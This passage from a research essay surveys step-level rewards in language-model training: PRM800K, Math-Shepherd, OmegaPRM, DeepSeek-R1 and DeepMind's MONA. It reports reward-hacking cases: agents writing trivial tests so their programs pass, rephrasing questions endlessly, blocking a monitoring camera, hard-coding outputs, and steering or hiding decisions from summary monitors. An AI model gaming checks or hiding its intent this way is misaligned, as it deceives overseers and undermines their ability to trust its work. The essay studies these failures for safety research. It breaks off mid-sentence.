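Lightman and colleagues also called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. They relied on Ought's essay and on Uesato and colleagues for the argument that models may game outcome measures. Developers under pressure to release the most capable model may avoid a safer method if it reduces performance. In their experiments, the method Lightman and colleagues considered safer also performed better, so they said it had a *negative alignment tax*. They hoped that developers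 would adopt it for its performance and get the safety as well.

The researchers measured performance but assumed the safety benefit, which their experiment could hardly test. They used the human step labels to train a reward model, but never used that model to train the generator. To teach the generator its format, they kept solutions with correct final answers, which is outcome supervision. Yet OpenAI's announcement said that process supervision "directly trains the model to produce a chain-of-thought" that people endorse.

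This matters because the safety argument is about what a model learns to do when it is rewarded, and a generator that never learns from its scores cannot learn to game them. Searching through 1,860 solutions does put some pressure on the reward model. The closest thing to safety evidence in the paper is that the PRM held steady on the easy problems, where the ORM declined. This shows that the PRM was less likely to give high scores to wrong solutions that had not been optimized to get them. Training a generator to exploit the PRM would be a more severe test.

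The labellers also knew the correct final answer, though unlike the 2022 annotators they did not see a worked solution. The researchers provided the answer to help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. But this experiment, like the one in 2022, could not show whether people can judge steps when nobody knows the right result, which may be much harder. When Zheng and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level expertise to find mistakes in solutions to competition problems, the experts hesitated when they were unsure of the correct approach. Even after receiving reference solutions, they disagreed so much that the researchers discarded about 30% of the cases.

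The choice of which solutions to label also depended on their final answers. In the second phase, labellers mostly saw solutions whose final answers had already been marked wrong. Few solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning can have been labelled, although step labels add the most for such solutions.

Some readers objected at once in *Alignment impact*, a forum thread about the announcement. One asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like in a maths problem, and another pointed out that the results were about capability and related to safety only by analogy. Both objections are fair, because a wrong step in algebra is only a mistake, and the paper contains no example of a model pursuing something its overseers would not want.

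The idea of a negative tax spread anyway. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, used process supervision as one of its examples and argued that researchers should look for more methods that improve safety and performance together. A commenter replied that "alignment tax" can mean how much safety work reduces the usefulness of AI, which may well be negative. It can also mean how much harder it is to build a safe and very powerful AI than a dangerous one, and that difference can remain large even if every safety method makes models more useful. The post's writers accepted the distinction.

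Even in the narrower sense, the sign of the tax depends on whether one counts the labeling work and which methods one compares. Checking final answers takes almost no effort, while PRM800K required people to label about 800,000 steps. The PRM beat one kind of ORM and majority voting at choosing among finished solutions, but if developers found a better way of using outcomes, the tax would be positive again and they would lose the commercial reason to prefer process supervision. OpenAI limited its claim to mathematics, and Lightman and colleagues said they did not know how far the result would extend beyond it.

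## Step labels without human judges, and the return to outcome rewards

The 800,000 labels in PRM800K covered one model's solutions to one kind of problem, so anyone with a different model or subject would have had to pay for new ones. Within seven months, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had replaced the human labellers with a program in *Math-Shepherd*. They gave cost as their reason, since labelling long solutions takes people with advanced skills.

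### Scoring a step by where it leads

Wang, Li and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. They measured that potential with a second language model, the *completer*:

1. The completer receives a solution that breaks off after the step in question.
2. It continues from there to a final answer, eight separate times. Each continuation is a rollout.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one.
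4. The share of rollouts that end correctly is the step's *soft* label. Its *hard* label is 1 if at least one rollout ends correctly, and 0 otherwise.

If six of the eight rollouts reach the right answer, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The method borrows from game-playing programs that evaluate a position by playing the game out from it many times.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. They trained their process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels, mostly for convenience, because a language model can learn two fixed labels without any change to its design. The PRM then chose among 256 solutions to each test problem. These are the results for the strongest of three solvers:

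| How the system chose | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| PRM | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| PRM combined with voting | 92.5% | 48.1% |

On MATH, the PRM's lead over the ORM comes to eight or nine problems.

Unlike Lightman and colleagues, *Math-Shepherd* also used the step scores to train a solver. This raised a small model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the scores came from an ORM. Before this training, the PRM was better than a majority vote at choosing among the solver's answers to MATH problems, but afterwards it was worse, at 41.1% against 42.3%. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that the reward model may no longer have been good enough to supervise the stronger solver.

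### Finding the first mistake with fewer rollouts

Running eight rollouts for every step of every solution takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it looks only for the first mistake and finds it by repeatedly halving the solution.

Suppose the first mistake in an eight-step solution is in step 7. The method starts with eight rollouts from the end of step 4. Two succeed, so it treats the first four steps as sound and searches the second half. From the end of step 6, four of eight succeed, so the mistake must be in step 7 or 8. From the end of step 7, none succeed, so the mistake is in step 7. This search takes 24 rollouts, whereas checking every step would take 64. The difference grows with length, because a solution of $M$ steps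 with $k$ rollouts at each point checked needs about $k\log_2 M$ rollouts instead of about $kM$.

OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and reuses them as new solutions to search. It favours rollouts that went wrong from a point where most others succeeded, much as OpenAI had favoured convincing wrong answers. It produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the step-by-step method on the same computing budget. Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million of them.

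Combining the PRM with voting over 64 solutions raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on the 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from voting, which reached 67.2% without any reward model. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K reached 67.6%, so the new labels improved accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems, over the human ones.

The human labellers had judged lines of reasoning, but Luo and colleagues cut each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length, regardless of where a thought began or ended. This does little harm to a method that only counts right answers. But a "step" may then be half a sentence, which a human overseer could hardly approve or reject.

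The method still needs people to supply the correct final answer to every problem. Luo and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out open-ended tasks.

### What a rollout label measures

A human labeller judges whether a step is correct. A rollout label estimates how likely the completer is to succeed from that point:

$$\text{label after step } t \approx P(\text{the completer reaches the right answer}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t)$$

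The ORM of Uesato and colleagues learned to predict the same thing in 2022, apart from the completer, and they called it outcome supervision. Their ORM learned from one result for each solution, while rollouts provide eight for each step, so the new labels are less noisy. But the labels are still about outcomes, even though researchers call the resulting model a process reward model.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of judgment can differ. A school buys 24 boxes of 13 pencils and gives away 50 pencils, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 262.

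| Step | Is it correct? | Rollouts that end correctly | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24 × 13 = 312" | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "24 × 13 = 302" | no | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A sound first step in an Olympiad problem | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, two rollouts carry on with 302 and get 252, while the other six redo the multiplication and get 262. The wrong step scores well because the completer usually repairs it. Such repairs do happen in practice. In 2022, the model that wrote about Julia's leaking boat got two lines wrong and still finished with the correct answer. In the last row, a sound step gets the worst possible label because the completer cannot solve the problem from any starting point.

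More rollouts make the soft label a better estimate of the chance of success, but they can make the hard label less accurate. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the hard label marks that mistake as correct whenever at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds. The probability of this is $1-0.9^N$, which is 34% for four rollouts and 57% for eight. *Math-Shepherd* reports this effect on 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. With four rollouts, the hard labels matched the manual ones 86% of the time, and with more rollouts they matched less often.

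The labels also depend on the completer's training data. Removing the test questions from that data markedly lowered the quality of the labels. The steps were the same, so the drop reflected only the completer's ability to finish the solutions.

### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had found that PRMs trained on human labels were better at finding mistakes than PRMs trained on machine-made labels. The machine-made labels came from rollouts and from a model judge, a large language model that read each solution and marked its steps.

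| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (score out of 100) | Right answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (same Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in their labels. The PRM trained on the model judge's labels was better at finding mistakes, while the one trained on rollout labels was slightly better at picking right answers. This is the expected result if rollout labels reflect outcomes.

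Rollout labels worked well on easy problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts was better at finding mistakes than the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, the rollout-trained PRM located the first mistake in only 12% of faulty solutions and accepted only 54% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels reached 30% and 86%, although its labels came only from the easier MATH problems.

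When a solution reached the right answer through a wrong step, the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM identified that step 14% of the time, compared with 38% for the PRM trained on human labels.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score, since that step most affects whether a solution is rejected. In four publicly available PRMs, it was the last step more than 40% of the time. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these models had shifted towards judging answers. The researchers attributed this to developers tuning PRMs on how often they pick a right answer.

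Rollout labels also require a different way of combining step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is correct. A rollout score instead estimates the solution's chance of success after a step. If that chance stays at 0.75 after each of three steps, the product is 0.42, which is too low. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best with rollout labels, while the product or the lowest score worked better with labels from people or a model judge.

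To fix this, they kept only the examples where the rollouts and the model judge agreed on the location of the mistake. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet a PRM trained on the rest found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A final version, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 for finding mistakes and chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, beating a majority vote by 1.4 points.

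Two other results are less encouraging for PRMs. Among larger models, a PRM chose the right answer 69.3% of the time and an ORM 68.9%, so step scores barely helped with the usual task of choosing answers. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was only prompted to look for mistakes, scored 87.9 at finding them, well above every PRM in the study.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) accepted that rollout labels measure future success and asked how best to use them. They noted that using these labels as rewards when training a solver had improved accuracy by only 1% or 2% over using an ORM.

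Part of the trouble is that a step inherits credit from the steps before it. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers this to 55%. Another has a 20% chance and its next step raises this to 40%. Ranked by chance of success, the harmful step wins. Setlur and colleagues instead reward the change that a step brings:

$$A^{\mu}_t = Q^{\mu}_t - Q^{\mu}_{t-1}$$

Here $Q^{\mu}_t$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after step $t$, and $\mu$ is the *prover*, the model that writes the rollouts. The harmful step now scores -0.05 and the helpful one +0.20. This score is the advantage, the same quantity that the COACH method took from a human trainer's praise and scolding.

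If the solver is its own prover, the progress reward adds nothing, because standard training on final answers already accounts for the solver's own advantages. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so neither one's success rate separates good steps from bad ones. A useful prover is somewhere in between. One way to build it is to let the solver make $K$ attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For a step that raises the solver's own chance from 10% to 20%, the arithmetic is as follows.

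| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| Best of 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

In the search experiments, the best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The prover can even be weaker than the solver. A 27-billion-parameter solver did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

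Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict progress so the system would not need new rollouts each time. On MATH problems, searching step by step with these predictions was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, solvers trained with progress rewards were more than 7% more accurate than those trained with an ORM alone, and the smaller of the two solvers learned about six times as fast. Progress rewards help early in training because they can reinforce a good step even when the rest of the solution fails.

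During training, each step receives

$$Q^{\pi}_t + \alpha A^{\mu}_t$$

where $\pi$ is the solver and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward. The second term credits a step with its own progress and nothing that happens later, as in myopic optimization. The first term credits it with the final result, so the training as a whole is not myopic. The progress term also depends on results, since it comes from rollouts, and the next section covers experiments in which agents exploited approval of that kind.

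Setlur and colleagues thought step rewards should serve to produce more right answers, rather than mainly to measure whether each step is mathematically correct, because a model might need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to the answer. An overseer in Christiano's sense might also approve of a false start that looked worth trying. But in this method a step earns the reward if it raises the prover's success rate, whatever the reason, and nobody judges whether it looked worth trying.

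### How adding up step scores invites padding

Multiplying step scores penalizes extra steps, but standard reinforcement learning adds rewards, which reverses the incentive. If every plausible step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5 and a fifty-step solution earns 45, whether or not either makes progress toward the answer.

In an extreme case that Setlur and colleagues observed, a solver's reward for each step was a strong prover's chance of success after that step. Restating the question does not hurt a strong prover's chances, so every restatement earned a high reward. The solver learned to rephrase the question over and over and never solved it. The solver in *Stop Summation* that only wrote about thinking earned its reward in much the same way.

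Progress rewards remove this incentive, at least on paper. If $q_t$ is the prover's chance of success after step $t$, then over a solution of $T$ steps

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_t-q_{t-1}) = q_T-q_0$$

All the terms in between cancel. The final value, $q_T$, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q_0$ depends only on the problem. The total is therefore the outcome reward minus a constant, and a restatement earns nothing. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that maximizing total progress, measured with any prover, leads to the same best policy as maximizing the outcome. They also constructed a case in which an agent that adds up chances of success, as the rephrasing solver did, falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the full reward.

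The cancellation requires exact values of $q_t$, but a real system uses a model's estimates. If the model overrates one kind of filler step by 0.05, twenty such steps earn as much reward as a right answer. Jia and colleagues' guarantee therefore weakens as the model's errors grow.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that it had trained without step rewards of this kind. The company had experience with such rewards, since Peiyi Wang, the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, had done that work as an intern there and later worked on the new model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from two simple rewards. One was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing final answers with known ones or running code against tests. The other was for putting the reasoning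 between the right markers.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Training compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 responses are right and all 16 have the correct format. Each right response gets a value of about +1.73, and each wrong one about -0.58. Every part of a response shares its value, so a faulty step in a response with the right answer is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it.

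R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
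2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people are too expensive at scale.
3. A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek gave no measurements for these reasons, and said that its failure did not prove that PRMs could not work. The first reason is the weakest for mathematics, since Luo and colleagues had trained a useful PRM on solutions split by length. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports the second. The solver that only rephrased questions supports the third, as does the *Math-Shepherd* PRM that fell behind its own solver. Setlur and colleagues had improved results with step rewards, but their models had 2 and 9 billion parameters, while R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion. A large model in a long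 training run has far more opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

The third reason applies equally to ORMs, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning tasks. It objected to learned reward models in general, whether they scored steps or outcomes. It still considered PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, where the solver does not learn from the scores. In reinforcement learning, it found their benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

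DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit a model, so it left the reasoning unsupervised to let the model find its own patterns. Process supervision, by contrast, had aimed for reasoning that people understand and endorse.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward depends only on the reasoning, not the answer, so it is a crude form of process supervision. It made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, so the alignment tax was positive.

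DeepSeek still used learned reward models for tasks without checkable answers. One rated helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. Another checked the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

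### Is it harder to learn from outcomes?

R1-Zero showed that a large model can learn to reason from final answers, but it did not show how much more data this takes than learning from good step labels. Jia and colleagues proved that the difference is at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

Their method turns outcome data into step data. The learner has a collection of past attempts, each with a total reward but no step rewards. It looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, then trains on them as if someone had supplied them. The learned rewards misjudge the value of a new policy by at most about

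$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The remaining quantity, $C$, measures how well the old attempts cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the old attempts did.

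$C$ compares single steps, which is surprising because data that contain only totals would seem to require good coverage of whole attempts. Suppose there are ten steps, and at each one the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain action. If earlier actions do not affect later states, the ratio is 2 for any single step and $2^{10}=1{,}024$ for the whole sequence of ten actions. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller ratio is enough. This is roughly because errors in the step rewards cannot keep cancelling out if many different attempts pass through the same state.

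The theorem requires good coverage, a total reward that equals the sum of the true step rewards, and a true reward function that is among those the learner considers. It also requires the attempts to come from a fixed policy, so the learner cannot collect new ones. R1-Zero does not meet this last requirement because it learned from new attempts of its own. Jia and colleagues left that case for future work.

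The advantage of comparing single steps also disappears for ordinary language models. Their state is everything written so far, so two solutions never share a state after they diverge, and the ratio for the last step equals the ratio for the whole solution. Jia and colleagues point this out for a related training method that works token by token. Process supervision depends on the same ratio, so the theorem still gives it no advantage, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for either kind of supervision.

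Polynomial factors can be large too. To keep the error fixed, the bound requires data in proportion to $H^3$, which is a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. Nobody has shown that learning from outcomes needs that much more data, but the theorem is consistent with both the roughly sixfold speed-up that Setlur and colleagues measured and the advantage of step labels that Lightman and colleagues found. Jia and colleagues conclude that such gaps probably come from the algorithms in use rather than from any basic lack of information in outcomes, though a gap matters just as much to a developer with a limited budget whichever the cause.

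### Step-level judges in 2026

Step-level judgment remained in use in some areas despite the return to final-answer rewards. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey from June 2026, calls process supervision increasingly important in mathematics and ranks methods by how little human input they need. It describes these methods as shifting the focus from checking outcomes to guiding the reasoning. The feedback does go to the reasoning steps, but OmegaPRM, one of the survey's main examples, gets every step label by checking outcomes.

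In one line of work, the judge reasons before giving a score. The first PRMs read a step and produced only a number. *R-PRM* (2025) proposed an early "reasoning-driven" alternative because human step labels were scarce, and rollout labels took a lot of compute and were biased and noisy. The critic that Fan and colleagues trained on final answers alone works in a similar way. Unlike a score alone, a written criticism gives a person something to check, though it can still be wrong and may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

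Outcome rewards are harder to apply to proofs, because a proof has no final number to compare with a reference. DeepSeek went back to a learned judge for proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). It trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then grade the whole proof, and it used the grades to train the model that writes the proofs. A further check tests whether the reported faults are real. The verifier resembles an ORM because it gives one grade to the whole proof, but that grade depends on whether the argument holds, which is what human step labellers had looked for.

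Rollouts from intermediate steps are harder to run for agents that use tools. A completer can restart a maths solution from any line with almost no effort. To restart a programming task from the middle, a developer has to restore every file to its earlier state, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A judge that estimates progress by reading the agent's work so far does not need to restart the task.

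*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026) describes such a judge, which uses an existing language model without further training. An ordinary model judge reports a single score, but this method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, for example, the result is 4.4, so the method can distinguish two attempts that would both have received a 4. Finer scales, repeated judgments and separate criteria improve it further. The method chose well among attempts at programming, robotics and medical tasks, and its scores also helped models learn from fewer attempts in robotics and mathematics.

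The researchers also provide extensions for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex that let users follow an agent's progress while it works. A user who steps in when the score drops is using it as a monitor, and the agent does not learn from it. If a developer trains the agent on the same score, training can reward the agent for appearing to make progress, and the judge has to withstand the optimization pressure that led DeepSeek to give up PRMs.

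## What step-level rewards keep and lose of the original safety property

Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, compares actions by the rating each would get on its own, so he gains nothing from an action whose only benefit is to raise his later ratings. Most systems trained on step-level rewards do not share this property.

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. The agent can write tests that cover the problem well, or trivial ones that almost any program would pass.

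| Tests | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Each step has its own score, and the overseer rightly prefers the honest tests. But if training adds up the scores, the agent learns to write trivial tests, because they lower the current step's score by only 0.1 and raise the later step's score by 0.5. If training credits the tests with their own score alone, the agent learns to write honest ones. Moderately discounting later rewards does not help, because honest tests earn the higher total only when the discount factor is below 0.2.

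This is multi-step reward hacking because the agent gains extra reward only by combining the two steps. The trivial tests earn nothing extra by themselves, and a trivial program would fail proper tests.

### How MONA restores the property

In January 2025 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed a training method called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The agent learns to choose

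$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval. Because the overseer looks ahead, the agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

The method also requires the overseer to judge an action without looking at what it led to. The overseer can still spend weeks researching the action, ask the agent to explain it, or train a model to predict the ratings. This is stricter than Christiano's 2014 proposal, which allowed the overseer to use hindsight.

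Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives, using a diagram of the training problem in which arrows show what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. In the example, the tests still affect the program's score, but that score no longer counts toward the reward for the tests.

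Under the theorem, the agent can still have a reason to mislead whoever gives the approval. The theorem also holds only if the diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. An overseer who waits to see how things turn out before approving adds that arrow, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a version of the test-writing task, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. They had 649 programming problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Each episode went as follows:

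1. The agent read a problem, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides, and wrote ten tests for it.
2. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests for validity and correctness. It ignored how well they covered the problem.
3. The agent wrote a program, which earned a score for the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

To find out whether the programs really worked, the researchers ran them on separate, high-quality tests that played no part in training.

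For the triangle problem, an agent could write ten tests that all use triangles with two equal sides. Every test would be correct, but a program that always answers "True" would pass them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write tests like these, all with the same expected output. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. The researchers trained ten agents with each method.

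Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the tests. The MONA agents had tried trivial tests during training too, so they did not avoid the hack merely by failing to discover it.

The overseer in this experiment was less helpful than the one in the numerical example. It ignored coverage, so it gave the agent hardly any more reward for thorough tests than for trivial ones. MONA removed the reward for making tests trivial, and the agent presumably kept writing the fairly sensible tests that the model already tended to write. A model that initially wrote worse tests might need better approval.

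The set-up was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already so good at these problems that training could not improve it, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected what the agent explored.

In another two-step task, an agent summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries, and was supposed to ignore the applicants' nationality. After ordinary training, its decisions still depended on nationality, although a monitor that read the summaries found almost nothing to penalize. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. Baker and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that penalizing a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

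### The camera and the boxes

Longer plans were impractical to study with language models, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a small grid world. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The designers want the agent to deliver one box and stop, but it can earn nearly twice as much by first blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

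The researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task properly. With accurate approval, a fully myopic agent delivered one box, as intended. As they lengthened the agent's horizon (the number of future steps whose rewards counted towards an action), it began to block the camera.

They then added random errors to the approval. The worse the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task at all. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn the hack. A designer could therefore make up for a poor overseer with a slightly longer horizon, but would have to know the horizon at which hacking begins. The researchers could see this in the grid world, but MONA is meant for situations where nobody can detect the hack.

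The team also found that MONA can remove a hack as well as avoid teaching one. When they used it to train an agent that already blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so.

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, has since begun to test what happens when the approval is less reliable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the exact approval with two small learned models. One predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of the hack. The difference between the two predictions served as the approval.

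| Training | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released with its code, so they confirm what the data contain but do not replicate the experiment. The last row comes from Heath's own training run, which lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and produced an agent that mostly failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero may be due to weak training instead of safe approval.

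The learned approval also loses one of MONA's main advantages, which is that DeepMind's overseers did not need to be able to recognize hacking. To train a model that predicts hacking, someone has to be able to recognize it in the examples.

### Why rollout labels bring the hack back

Approving actions without considering their results takes a lot of work, because someone has to think about every action in advance. It takes less work to let a frozen copy of an agent finish the episode and use the final reward as the approval.

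In the numerical example, suppose the frozen copy scores 0.5 when it starts from honest tests and 1.0 when it starts from trivial ones. MONA's rule adds this approval to the immediate reward:

$$\text{honest: } 0.8+0.5=1.3 \qquad\qquad \text{trivial: } 0.7+1.0=1.7$$

These are the same totals as in ordinary training, so the agent writes trivial tests again, even though training treats each step separately.

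Farquhar and colleagues found this effect in the loan task. A frozen model decided on each application from the agent's summary, and the approval depended on the quality of that decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. Freezing the model removes the agent's reason to cooperate with its future self, but the agent can still learn to exploit the frozen model.

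The same concern applies to process reward models (PRMs) trained on rollout labels, which score a step by whether another model can reach the right answer from it. A step gets a good label if it helps that model succeed, whether by sound reasoning or in some way the designers would reject. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such labels from MONA, including those of *Math-Shepherd*.

In school mathematics this may do little harm, because a solver cannot change the reference answer. The risk is greater when early steps can influence how the result is measured, as when an agent writes its own tests. A PRM trained on trivial tests and their results would learn to score such tests highly. Without them in its training data, it might not reward them at first, but retraining it on the agent's newer work could teach it to. This is an inference from the loan experiment, which used rollouts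 directly rather than training a PRM.

There are many ways to produce approval, and Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them from roughly the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and rates the action by whether it would help them.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
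3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

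They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. The third has a less obvious danger. Traders in a prediction market might notice a hidden trick in the agent's work and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing it existed. A more accurate forecast can therefore make the approval less safe if the forecast is about the measured reward rather than what the overseer wants.

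An agent has Arthur's property only if its approval ignores results and its training keeps the steps apart. The methods in earlier sections differ on both points:

| Training method | Do the scores ignore observed results? | Does each step train only on its own score? |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | yes | yes |
| Uesato and colleagues' PRM training, 2022 | mostly | yes |
| Human step labels, with the scores added up | yes | no |
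| Rollout labels, one step at a time | no | yes |
| Rollout labels, with the scores added up | no | no |

The 2022 entry says "mostly" because that PRM began as a model trained on final answers.

### What a single step can still do

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into one step. During the project, some agents in the test-writing task wrote programs that hard-coded the expected outputs. Such programs are long, so the final version discouraged them with a penalty of 0.002 points per character, which cancelled out the full reward for passing the tests at 500 characters. The designers could set this penalty because they knew about the hack, so they were still relying on someone noticing the problem.

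Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. They advise designers to make each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable damage. This could severely restrict a very capable agent, and they do not know how small the steps would have to be.

MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer cannot foresee. The MONA paper's example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. When the measure of success is flawed, a baffling action may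 be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may not be able to tell which.

MONA doesn't have to limit an agent to what the overseer can do. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert, because it picks the best next step while the expert may not. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can find the policy with the highest measured reward if approval reflects how well an optimal agent would do. But in the test-writing example, an optimal agent scores 1.0 after trivial tests, so this approval would favour trivial tests.

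### Ngo's doubts about myopic training

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo used a similar observation in 2020 to argue against myopic training. Suppose approval equals the most reward an agent can still earn after each action. A myopic agent that maximizes this approval behaves the same as an ordinary agent that maximizes total reward. If planning far ahead helps the ordinary agent, it also helps the myopic agent work out which actions the overseer will rate highly.

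He also showed that the conversion works in the other direction. For any approval function $M$, ordinary training leads to the same behaviour if the reward is

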